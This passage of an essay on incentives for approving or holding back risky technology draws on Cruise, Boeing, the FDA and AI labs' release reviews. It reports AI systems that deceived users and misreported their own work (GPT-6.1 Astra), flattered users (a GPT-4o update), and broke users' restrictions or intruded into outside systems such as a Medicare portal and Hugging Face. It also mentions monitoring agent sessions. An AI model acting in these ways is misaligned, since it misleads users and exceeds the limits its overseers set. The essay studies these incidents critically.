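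The chance of discovery should also include false discoveries. Lehner and Yeo warn that experts who look back at an error often overestimate their ability to have avoided it. These experts may therefore blame the AI for misses that the clinician would have made anyway.

A decision maker can sometimes reduce the blame by changing how people use a tool. In one simulation, clinicians accepted the AI's reading whenever it was confident and handled the rest themselves. Patients gained most when the AI and the clinicians tended to make different mistakes, but that was also when the decision maker fared worst, because the AI caused more misses. In another simulation, clinicians ignored the AI whenever it found no cancer. Nearly all the blame disappeared, and patients kept about 85% of the benefit.

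Even without numbers, a list of which mistakes would come to light may be enough to show which way a reviewer is being pushed. Lehner and Yeo apply this to COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Suppose parole boards replace it with a more accurate one. If the new algorithm recommends parole for someone COMPAS would have kept in prison, and that person commits a serious crime, journalists can find out. If it keeps someone in prison whom COMPAS would have released, nobody learns what that person would have done. All the bad news is therefore about the new algorithm. If boards used both algorithms side by side, they could also discover crimes by people whom only COMPAS had recommended for release.

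### What happened at Cruise

Lehner and Yeo open their paper with Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, which lost its California permits after an accident in October 2023. About a week earlier, Cruise had published a study in which its cars caused 94% fewer crashes than human ride-hail drivers. In their view, a freak accident that a human driver would not have caused outweighed a large benefit. The official records complicate this account.

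California's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, had authorised Cruise and its rival Waymo to run driverless cars in San Francisco only recently, in August 2023, according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Both companies also needed permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian, knocked her into the path of a Cruise car and fled. According to California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the Cruise car braked hard but ran over her before stopping. It then tried to pull over with the woman still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. Cruise later explained that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

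Cruise met the California DMV the next day. According to the DMV, the video Cruise showed ended when the car first stopped, and Cruise did not mention that the car had moved again. The DMV learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. A Cruise employee described the crash by phone to a CPUC analyst on 3 October but left out the dragging, and the CPUC did not receive the full video until 19 October. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) counted 15 days without a full account.

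Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, and did not correct the omission in a report ten days after the accident. It later admitted to a criminal charge of filing a false record with intent to influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. But Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on the same day as the first report, so it did not consistently conceal the dragging.

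Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. In the findings that Cruise published, the firm concluded that staff had meant to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but that internet problems had probably spoiled three of the showings. It found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that both Cruise and GM were clients of the firm. Smith thinks it is clearer that Cruise deceived the public, because it decided not to update its first press statement after learning that the statement was incomplete.

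On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It might have suspended the permits for the dragging alone, but nobody can know what it would have done if Cruise had described the whole accident on 3 October.

The fines that followed were for what Cruise failed to tell officials. It paid $112,500 to the CPUC, according to Claims Journal (2024), and $1.5 million to NHTSA, as Chapman (2024) reported for the Associated Press. The criminal fine was $500,000. Nine people, including several senior leaders, left in December 2023, and Cruise attributed their departures to its "deficient response" to the accident. The chief executive also left.

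Anyone using Cruise to estimate the penalty for a wrong approval should therefore exclude the penalty for hiding the harm afterwards. An approver who combines the two will overestimate l and become too cautious. It is also unclear whether the accident ended the business. GM (2024) said it stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis because of the considerable time and resources the work would need, though the accident may well have added to both.

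Waymo's own incidents help to separate the two penalties. When one of its cars struck a child near a school in January 2026, Waymo told NHTSA the same day. The agency opened an investigation five days later, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The child had minor injuries, so the case doesn't show that openness alone would have saved Cruise.

A later decision gives more support to Lehner and Yeo. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, after three of them entered an active construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). A good average record evidently doesn't protect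 a company from the consequences of a few striking failures.

But the DMV may have been right. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the cars kept entering construction zones even after Waymo took corrective action over similar incidents in May. The ban also left Waymo free to operate on ordinary streets. Waymo's overall record provides little evidence about how its cars handle freeway roadworks, because it began carrying passengers on California freeways only in November 2025.

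### A developer's reviewer, a hospital manager and a licensing official

The table below applies the procedure to three imaginary people. The numbers are invented, and the penalty for losing one's job is set at 100. To make the results comparable, suppose that in each case a wrong approval does ten times as much damage to society as a wrong delay.

| Person | Mistake | Chance of discovery in time | Share of blame | Penalty | Personal cost |
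|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer at an AI developer | Wrong approval | 20% | 10% | 100 | 2 |
| Reviewer at an AI developer | Wrong delay | 100% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| Hospital manager | Wrong approval | 80% | 50% | 50 | 20 |
| Hospital manager | Wrong delay | 1% | 100% | 10 | 0.1 |
| Licensing official | Wrong approval | 80% | 50% | 100 | 40 |
| Licensing official | Wrong delay | 20% | 50% | 10 | 1 |

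The developer's reviewer is penalised only twice as heavily for a wrong approval as for a wrong delay, so the incentives favour approval. Harm from a released model may take months to appear, and investigators may struggle to trace it to the model, let alone to one person's advice. By contrast, the launch team notices a hold the same day and knows who asked for it. The penalty for a hold may be no worse than a cooler performance review, but it is almost certain.

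The table probably understates this reviewer's incentive to approve. Colleagues can't tell on the day whether a hold is right, so they may resent a justified hold as much as a mistaken one. If the reviewer loses 1 for every hold, a wrong approval leaves them only 1 worse off than a hold would have. The two mistakes are then equally bad for the reviewer, so their threshold is 50%, while society's would be about 9%.

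The hospital manager has the opposite incentive. A wrong approval is 200 times as bad for the manager as a wrong delay, for the reasons in the radiology example. This could change if the hospital has a long waiting list that the tool would shorten. Patients and staff notice a queue every day, and they may know that other hospitals have used the tool to reduce theirs. If this raised the chance of discovering a wrong delay to 40%, the ratio would fall to five and the incentives would favour adoption.

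For the official, the ratio is 40, which also favours delay. After a disaster, journalists and legislators can easily find out who approved the licence. On the day the DMV suspended Cruise, for example, San Francisco's city attorney publicly repeated a call for the CPUC to reverse its decision on expanding robotaxi services (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles*, 2023). A developer that should have got a licence but didn't will complain too, but the official can usually answer that the evidence was incomplete.

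Complaints from industry can also make officials too lenient. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, argued that officials held accountable through complaints may avoid them by giving people what they want. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, modelled a regulator who wants to do a good job but also to look competent. The regulated company knows its own costs, so it can publicise a decision that was wrongly tough and say nothing about one that was wrongly generous. Less able regulators then have a reason to be generous, because those mistakes stay hidden.

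Leaver tested this on the state commissions that regulate US electricity companies. In theory, commissioners with longer terms should worry less about how future employers see them, and so be more willing to review a company's prices when its costs fall. Having six-year rather than five-year terms was associated with a rise of about six percentage points in the yearly chance of a review. The rise was about twelve points where operating costs were lowest and zero where they were highest. An extra year in the term was also associated with savings of around $20 a year for the average household. Term lengths were not random, so other differences between states may explain part of these results, although Leaver used statistical methods to reduce that problem.

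The length of the official's term also affects the figures in the table. Suppose the harm from a model usually takes years to emerge and the official leaves next year. If the chance of discovery before the official leaves falls from 80% to 10%, the personal cost of a wrong approval falls from 40 to 5. The ratio is then five, and the incentives favour approval.

Since the inputs will usually be guesses, it helps to check how wrong they would have to be to change the answer. The hospital manager's ratio would have to be too high by a factor of 20, the official's too high by a factor of four, and the reviewer's too low by a factor of five. A single guess could easily be off by a factor of four or five, so for the official and the reviewer it makes sense to look for evidence before acting on the answer.

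### Records that would reveal the push

An organisation can check many of these guesses against its own records:

- How often do senior people overrule a hold, and how often do they overrule a recommendation to release?
- Has anyone received criticism for a delay, in a performance review or in messages from colleagues? Has anyone received it for a release?
- What happened to the pay and careers of people who recommended holds, compared with people who recommended release?
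- How many reviews has the organisation carried out after a harmful release, and how many after a costly delay? If it has never examined a delay, the chance of discovering that one was wrong is probably low.
- When reviewers asked for more evidence, how often did it change the decision? If it almost never did, they may have wanted protection from blame more than information.
- How long do people stay in the post, compared with how long harm usually takes to appear?

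None of these records is enough on its own to show which way a reviewer is being pushed. If executives overrule half of all holds, they may be putting pressure on reviewers, or the reviewers may be too cautious. A record with no overruled holds is also ambiguous, because reviewers may have stopped recommending holds that they expect executives to overrule. If a reviewer raised a serious concern in an early draft and dropped it from the final advice without new evidence, someone should ask why.

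A lack of criticism is ambiguous too. Perhaps nobody has criticised a delay because no delay did much damage, or perhaps the people harmed never knew. To find out which, someone could estimate how much each of a sample of past holds harmed users, including any holds that turned out to be unnecessary.

Reviewers could also answer a version of the paired questions that Calkin and colleagues put to fire managers. For each invented case, they would say what they expect to recommend, and then what they would recommend if nobody's reaction mattered. If they would hold back more systems when reactions don't matter, they feel pressure to approve, and if they would release more, they feel pressure to delay. An outsider should collect the answers, since a reviewer who fears blame may not want a manager to read them. In a team of four or five, it may be easy to tell who gave which answers even if they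 are anonymous, so the outsider may have to combine results from several teams or companies.

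## What pushes reviewers inside AI companies to approve too readily

The imaginary reviewer at an AI developer in the last section had an incentive to approve, because a wrong approval would have hurt that person too little compared with a wrong delay. Real reviewers probably face similar pressures, but companies rarely publish what their staff advised, so there is little direct evidence. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which has admitted that one launch was a mistake, called off another, and faced press reports that it rushed its testing. Aviation has better records, because Congress investigated how Boeing's own employees certified its aircraft.

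### Why a hold costs the reviewer more than a harm

Colleagues notice a hold at once and know who asked for it, as in the last section's example. The company can also put a rough price on the delay. It loses the revenue the model would have earned, and if a rival launches first, some customers may leave for good. Tech Brew describes AI companies as competing fiercely for customers while many prepare to list on the stock market. A missed launch is especially awkward when investors are about to decide what the company is worth.

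When a company delays a model, customers who switch to a rival's similar model still get most of what they wanted, and the rival earns the revenue that the company loses. Competition therefore makes the delay look more expensive from inside the company than it is for society as a whole.

Harm from a release usually takes time to appear, and it has several causes. When a criminal uses a model to commit fraud, the criminal and perhaps a careless bank also contribute to the harm. Most victims are outside the company and cannot tell which model contributed.

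The effect on a company's approval threshold depends on how much of each cost the company bears. Take the earlier example, in which a wrong approval costs society 99 and a wrong delay costs it 1. If the company would pay for a twentieth of the harm but would have earned a quarter of the benefit, it loses 4.95 from a wrong approval and 0.25 from a wrong delay. Its threshold is then

$$\frac{0.25}{0.25+4.95}\approx 4.8\%$$

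which is almost five times the 1% that would be right for society. If the company bore the same fraction of both costs, its threshold would stay at 1%, however small that fraction was. So it isn't enough to point out that outsiders suffer most of the harm, because outsiders also enjoy much of the benefit. The company leans towards release only if it bears a smaller share of the harm than of the cost of delay. Competition makes that more likely.

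### Models that only employees use

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, for example to write code and run experiments. A reviewer who withdraws a model takes away a tool that colleagues rely on, but if the reviewer lets staff use an unsafe model and the damage stays inside the company, hardly anyone outside will hear about it.

OpenAI has described a model that repeatedly broke its users' restrictions during internal use. The company built a monitor that follows whole working sessions and can pause them, then put the model back into use. When staff replayed some of the sessions that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour.

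An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon thought it was a good sign for safety that the company had taken down a "well loved system" even though this set back "internal acceleration", meaning faster work inside the company. The blog thezvi, which quoted the remark, agreed that the decision was good news but thought it was bad news that anyone found it remarkable. The remark also shows that the decision hurt colleagues who liked the system and worked faster with it. They would have noticed at once that it was gone, whereas outsiders learned of the problem only because OpenAI chose to publish it.

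Other incidents came to light after affecting outsiders. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and that the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, a month later. An organisation that suffers a break-in has good reason to ask who was responsible. When an agent misbehaves only on its developer's own computers, nobody has the same reason to ask, so the reviewer who cleared it for internal use is less likely to be blamed.

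### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Staff ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and checked its safety. They also ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Experienced staff also talked to the model informally to get a feel for it.

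OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, and users in the trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI also had no launch test for sycophancy. It had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because a few testers were uneasy. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

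Willison (2025), commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was overruling the testers on the basis of automated tests and A/B results. The A/B results were also weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and judged the A/B test by the same kind of ratings, so the new version would naturally do well.

The testers' unease should have counted for more under the logic of the approval threshold, because even a modest chance of harm is a good reason to hold a release and look more closely when users lose little by waiting. This was one of several updates to an existing model, so they would have lost little from a delay of a few weeks.

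But the case is weak evidence that incentives caused the mistake. OpenAI doesn't mention a rival, a deadline or any pressure on the testers in its account. Leaders who faced no blame asymmetry might also have launched, since they lacked a test for the problem and the testers hadn't named it. OpenAI writes "we" throughout, which is reasonable for a collective failure but leaves unclear whether any individual faced consequences for the decision. If no one did, the next approver has little personal reason to choose differently.

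People also discovered this mistake unusually fast. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about a day. Users could see the flattery in their own conversations. A subtler change, such as one that made people slightly more dependent on a chatbot's approval, could have lasted much longer without anyone tracing it to an update.

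OpenAI had used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress, and did not let them block a launch directly. It promised to start treating deception, unreliability and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B test looked good. This gives a cautious tester a rule to cite, which is easier than asking executives to trust a feeling.

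### Less time for testing

A company can also weaken a review by leaving too little time for it. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of the original GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date. Staff told the paper that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

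In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups just days to test its newest models, compared with months for earlier ones. OpenAI attributed the shorter periods to more efficient testing, including automation. Automation could save that much time, since a computer can run in an afternoon tests that once took people weeks, but automated tests check for problems that somebody has already thought of. The GPT-4o update, which launched two weeks after the report, had a problem that OpenAI's tests didn't cover.

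The length of a test matters most when the test finds nothing. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, which a month of testing finds 90% of the time and a week of testing finds 50% of the time, and neither test raises false alarms. If a month of testing finds nothing, the chance that the model is flawed is about 1.1%. If a week of testing finds nothing, the chance is about 5.3%. A reviewer could truthfully report in either case that testing found no serious problem, though the risk is nearly five times as high after the shorter test.

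An approver who wants to launch may not ask about the difference. A reviewer who insists on it becomes the person asking for three more weeks with no evidence that anything is wrong. When the company has already set the launch date, missing evidence tends to count in favour of release.

These reports concern 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI's more recent conduct suggests greater caution. In August 2026 it slowed GPT-6 Astra to add safety testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described this as possibly the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to strengthen security. It held back certain larger training runs for longer, and restarted its large paused run on 28 August once new requirements were in place.

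### Rules that loosen when a rival's do

A rival's launch can put pressure on even a reviewer who doesn't care about market share, because it can change what the rules require. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers the case in which another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that in this case "we may adjust our requirements". Critics of the framework seized on that line, according to Fortune (2025).

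To make such a change, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause still seems to apply, since OpenAI (2026) wrote in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. But eWeek reported that in August the company said the original version, written largely in 2023, was obsolete for systems that can hack autonomously, so a future version may treat rivals differently.

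A good argument for such clauses is that a second model adds less harm if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's model. In the earlier example, reducing the harm of a wrong approval from 99 to 9 raises the right threshold from 1% to 10%. A reviewer who ignored this would sometimes deprive users of a useful model without making anyone safer.

The person applying the clause often wants it to apply. The rival's safeguards are hard to judge from outside, and colleagues are eager to catch up. If two companies each treat the other's release as a reason to relax, both can end up with weaker rules than either would have chosen alone. OpenAI's last condition limits this, because two companies can't each be more protective than the other, but it works only if outsiders can compare their safeguards. The promise of a public acknowledgement probably helps the reviewer more, because critics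 can see the decision and have something to check. Anthropic deals with the same problem by requiring its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve decisions that rest largely on this kind of argument.

Shared rules would remove some of the pressure to approve. O'Brien and colleagues warned in 2023 that a company that pulls a model for safety reasons could lose out to less careful competitors. OpenAI now makes a similar argument, saying that its own pause hurt it competitively and that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). OpenAI's proposal would require developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing agreed capability limits, but it leaves open where the first limit should be and how to pass the check. If rivals had to stop at the same point, the company would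 not lose customers to them because a reviewer asked for a hold.

### Why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report from earlier that day that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. The model was meant to do harder tasks with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was less prone to "laziness" but "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task or for how it reported its work to users.

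According to Stanciuc, the Journal reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model also used outside tools and services in ways that went beyond its task, without asking permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised the concerns behind the decision.

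In April 2025, OpenAI let good figures outweigh testers' unease about the GPT-4o update, and poor results on deception could not directly block a launch. Seventeen months later, concerns about honesty and staying within limits stopped the launch of a major model. OpenAI seems to have done what it promised after the GPT-4o update. At the least, a company with strong commercial reasons to launch does not always give in to pressure to approve.

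But the decision came when a wrong approval would have been unusually damaging to OpenAI and its leaders. The company's agents had breached outside systems twice that summer. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that former researchers had issued widely shared warnings and some employees had resigned. Beaumont notes that AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. An approver who cared only about avoiding blame might well have held back a model that had just failed tests for honesty and for staying within its authorised task.

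The delay may also have hurt OpenAI less than usual. It had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, the week before the decision. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had so little spare computing capacity that it had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by postponing a new product. Still, OpenAI gave up the chance to announce the model at its developer conference the next day. It soon had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November.

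OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September although it was harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI also called it its most aligned model to date, and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect restrictions and stay within its authorised task, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. The release may have been right, since better behaviour can outweigh weaker monitoring. But when a model is harder to monitor, it is also harder to discover later that approving it was a mistake. The company therefore has less incentive to hold back a model for this kind of flaw than for deception that shows up plainly in tests.

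In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. This could help its reviewers, since colleagues have less reason to blame them for delays that leaders have publicly attributed to the rules. However, a company under political pressure has a reason to advertise its caution, and slower releases don't show how it treats a reviewer who asks for one more delay. The internal records listed in the last section would be better evidence of that.

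One cancelled launch can't show how often reviewers approve too readily. The public heard about GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI held it back at a late stage. If reviewers had doubts about another model and dropped them, or raised them and were overruled, outsiders might never know.

### Boeing's company-employed certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration lets some employees of aircraft manufacturers certify designs on its behalf, though the manufacturers pay them. Their signature can settle whether part of an aircraft meets the rules, so they are closer to approvers than most AI reviewers are.

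The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure examined how this worked at Boeing after two 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Its September 2020 final report includes a survey that Boeing gave its certifiers in November 2016, a few months before the FAA certified the MAX. Of those who responded, 39% said they had perceived potential "undue pressure", and 29% worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

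The survey measured what people felt, so it doesn't show how many approved something they should have rejected. Most respondents did not say they felt pressure, and some of those who did may have resisted it. But nearly three in ten were afraid to report pressure, which suggests that Boeing's managers could not rely on complaints to tell them how common it was.

The committee also found cases in which certifiers knew of a safety concern and did not pass it on to the FAA. Some had raised the concern inside Boeing, but Boeing did not change the design adequately. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when the MAX's new flight-control software activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share the test result with the FAA, and the software later played a part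 in both crashes.

Boeing's 737 MAX was competing with a new Airbus model, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the MAX. Anyone at Boeing who argued for simulator training was therefore arguing for a cost that managers could calculate in advance. A crash would cost far more, but that cost was uncertain and lay in the future.

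Boeing's certifiers faced pressure to approve despite conditions that should have kept it in check. Investigators examine every airliner crash in detail, so a fatal mistake is likely to be discovered, and records show who signed what. The certifiers also had a formal duty to a government agency. The crashes cost Boeing billions of dollars, which suggests that even a huge penalty for a company may not change the consequences its employees expect for themselves in the short term.

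An AI reviewer usually has less protection than Boeing's certifiers had, because harm from a model is harder to trace than a crash and the reviewer normally answers only to the company. But some AI reviewers take the job because they are worried about AI, so they may be more willing to resist than Boeing's certifiers, who were engineers in a large manufacturing programme, many with careers at the company to think about.

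### Cautious reviewers and the approvers who can overrule them

A serious objection is that companies may hire safety staff for their caution. If so, those staff may already lean towards delay, and pressure to approve might only bring them back to the right threshold for approval.

Guilt could be enough to correct the reviewer's incentives in the last section's example. The imaginary reviewer at a developer expected to lose 2 units from a wrong approval and 1 from a wrong delay, when the ratio should have been ten to one. Correcting the ratio would take another 8 units of expected loss from a wrong approval. If the reviewer has a 20% chance of learning about the harm, guilt worth 40 units would add those 8, on a scale where losing the job is worth 100. Many people who choose to work on safety would presumably feel at least that bad about approving a deployment that caused serious harm.

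Hiring is only part of the selection, because some of the people most worried about AI won't work for a developer at all, and others leave. When Jan Leike resigned as co-leader of one of OpenAI's safety teams in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Departures like his can make a company more careful by drawing public attention, but they also remove a cautious person from the next review. Those who stay may on average be more comfortable with the company's decisions, or more used to losing arguments.

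Reviewers only advise the executives who decide whether to deploy. At OpenAI, for example, leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation. A company doesn't usually choose its chief executive for caution, and the executive hears about revenue and rivals every day. So even if every reviewer leans towards delay, the company may still lean towards release.

A reviewer's caution can even backfire, because an approver who knows about it will discount the advice. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and compare two reviewers:

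| Reviewer | Dangerous models held | Safe models held | Risk after advice to hold | Risk after advice to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| Very cautious | 95% | 40% | 21% | 0.9% |

A very cautious reviewer catches more dangerous models but also objects to many safe ones. Their objections are weaker evidence of danger, though their recommendations to release are more reassuring.

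If a wrong approval is ten times as bad for society as a wrong delay, the approver should hold any model whose risk of being dangerous is above about 9%, and so should follow either reviewer's advice to hold. But if the approver would lose only three times as much from a wrong approval as from a wrong delay, the approver's threshold rises to 25%. An approver with this threshold still follows the balanced reviewer and stops 80% of dangerous models. With the very cautious reviewer, the approver overrules every hold, because the risk after a hold is only 21%, and so releases every dangerous model.

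In practice, reviewers give reasons as well as a yes or no, and an approver who reads them can tell a serious concern from a routine one. This is easier when the reviewer gives a probability, since an approver might dismiss a warning of a 5% risk but would have to take a 60% risk seriously. Still, the calculation shows that a company can't correct a lenient approver simply by hiring more cautious reviewers.

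Similarly, in aviation, the committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging. The experts worked for a public safety agency and had no stake in Boeing's sales. This independence protected their advice, but they didn't make the final decision.

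## What pushes approvers to hold back too long

Researchers have studied excessive caution longest in drug approval. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company must persuade the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. If the FDA approves a harmful drug, doctors can often identify the patients it hurt, but if the FDA is slow to approve a good one, nobody can tell which patients died because of the delay.

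Henry Miller, who worked at the FDA for about 15 years, wrote in *Drug Kingpin* (Issues in Science and Technology) that approving a harmful drug exposes officials to press attacks and congressional investigations and can be "a career killer", while keeping a good drug from patients is "usually a nonevent". According to Miller, officials who feel vaguely uneasy about a product therefore tend to delay or block it. Miller also thinks the FDA regulates too much, so his account is partly advocacy.

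*Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay on an advocacy site, adds that bad approvals are usually corrected because harmful drugs lead to complaints and medical review. A wrong delay prompts no similar scrutiny, so an overcautious agency has little chance to learn that it is overcautious.

### Thalidomide and the cost of the 1962 law

In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that the FDA became powerful by protecting its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, scientists, drug companies and the public. One of the agency's most famous decisions was medical officer Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in other countries. In the summer of 1962, the Washington Post called Kelsey a heroine and President Kennedy awarded her a medal, as Asterisk recounts in an article on Carpenter's book.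 By October, Congress had given the FDA more power.

Frances Kelsey got credit for refusing to approve thalidomide because other countries had allowed it, so Americans could see the harm she had spared them. Most people who rightly hold something back have no such comparison. An AI approver might have one if a rival released a similar model and it did serious harm.

The 1962 law required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated the cost of this requirement in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), Peltzman found that the law and the FDA's procedures halved the number of new drugs each year and doubled the cost of developing one, without making ineffective drugs less common. Peltzman put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year, from illness and death that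 the missing drugs could have prevented. A later Cato Institute article cites a steeper fall, from an average of 50 innovative drugs a year in the late 1950s to 17 a year after 1965.

The law may not explain the whole fall, since companies may also have had fewer easy discoveries left. Peltzman's estimate shows that caution can be very expensive, but it doesn't show that fear of blame made officials cautious. Even officials with nothing to fear would have approved fewer drugs once they had to see proof that each one worked.

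### The best error rate for each disease

A useless drug can do well in a trial by luck. The usual standard limits the chance of this to 2.5%. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated what the limit should be for 25 of the deadliest diseases in the United States. They found that it should be between 23.9% and 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and between 1.2% and 1.5% for prostate cancer, so the usual standard is much too strict for the first and too lax for the second.

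Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) explained the method in an earlier version of the paper. They assumed that a drug is as likely to work as not, and that a useless drug still has side effects. They set the harm from approving a useless drug at 0.07 per patient, on a scale where death is 1. The harm from rejecting a drug that works is the severity of the disease, which they estimated from deaths and disability among people who have it. They also counted harm during the trial, when some participants take a useless drug or everyone else waits for a good one. They then chose the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

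The table gives some of their 2015 results, which differ slightly from the final ones. The last column applies the approval threshold formula to their costs. It shows the highest probability of being useless that a drug can have after its trial and still deserve approval.

| Disease | Severity | Best limit on a useless drug passing by luck | Highest acceptable chance that the drug is useless |
|---|---|---|---|
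| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 91% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 88% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 63% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 42% |

In this model, it is right to approve a pancreatic cancer drug that probably doesn't work, because the patients have so little to lose. The usual standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five.

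The model probably overstates the case for leniency, because it assumes that a drug that works removes the whole burden of the disease, which few cancer drugs do. If a drug for pancreatic cancer removed a tenth of the burden, the loss from rejecting it would be about 0.07. One form of pneumonia in the study has that severity and a similar number of patients, and its best limit is 4.5%, which is still above 2.5% but by much less. In practice, the FDA also has discretion to accept a higher risk of failure when patients have few other options, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

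Fear of blame for bad approvals doesn't easily explain why the standard is too lax for some diseases. A simpler explanation is that regulators adopted one number and applied it widely. Montazerhodjat and Lo trace the number to other industries, particularly manufacturing. A fixed number may still protect officials, since it is hard to blame someone for following the usual rule.

### Patients who noticed the delay

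In the 1980s, people with AIDS and cancer organised to demand faster access to drugs. They accused the FDA of lacking compassion, and Carpenter thought this accusation did far more to change the agency than economists' complaints about slow approvals. The FDA let some patients take experimental drugs, and it began to approve other drugs based on fewer trials or early signs of benefit.

Carpenter (2002) also found that the FDA reviewed drugs faster when the disease got more media coverage and when the richest group representing its patients had more money. Severe diseases may attract more of both, and severity would be a good reason to hurry, although Carpenter controlled for numerous clinical factors. One would expect this result if officials respond to the chance that a delay will be discovered. A rich patient group can find out that a drug is stuck in review and tell reporters, which patients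 with a neglected disease can't easily do.

Pressure from people harmed by delay can also go too far. In 2016 Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug review centre, overruled her staff and approved Exondys, a drug for a form of muscular dystrophy, despite limited evidence that it helped. The Asterisk article, whose author used to work at the FDA, describes the agency as the fastest drug reviewer in the world in recent years. The FDA is the standard example of an overcautious approver, but it stopped being one once the people harmed by delay could make themselves heard.

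### What happened when the FDA got deadlines

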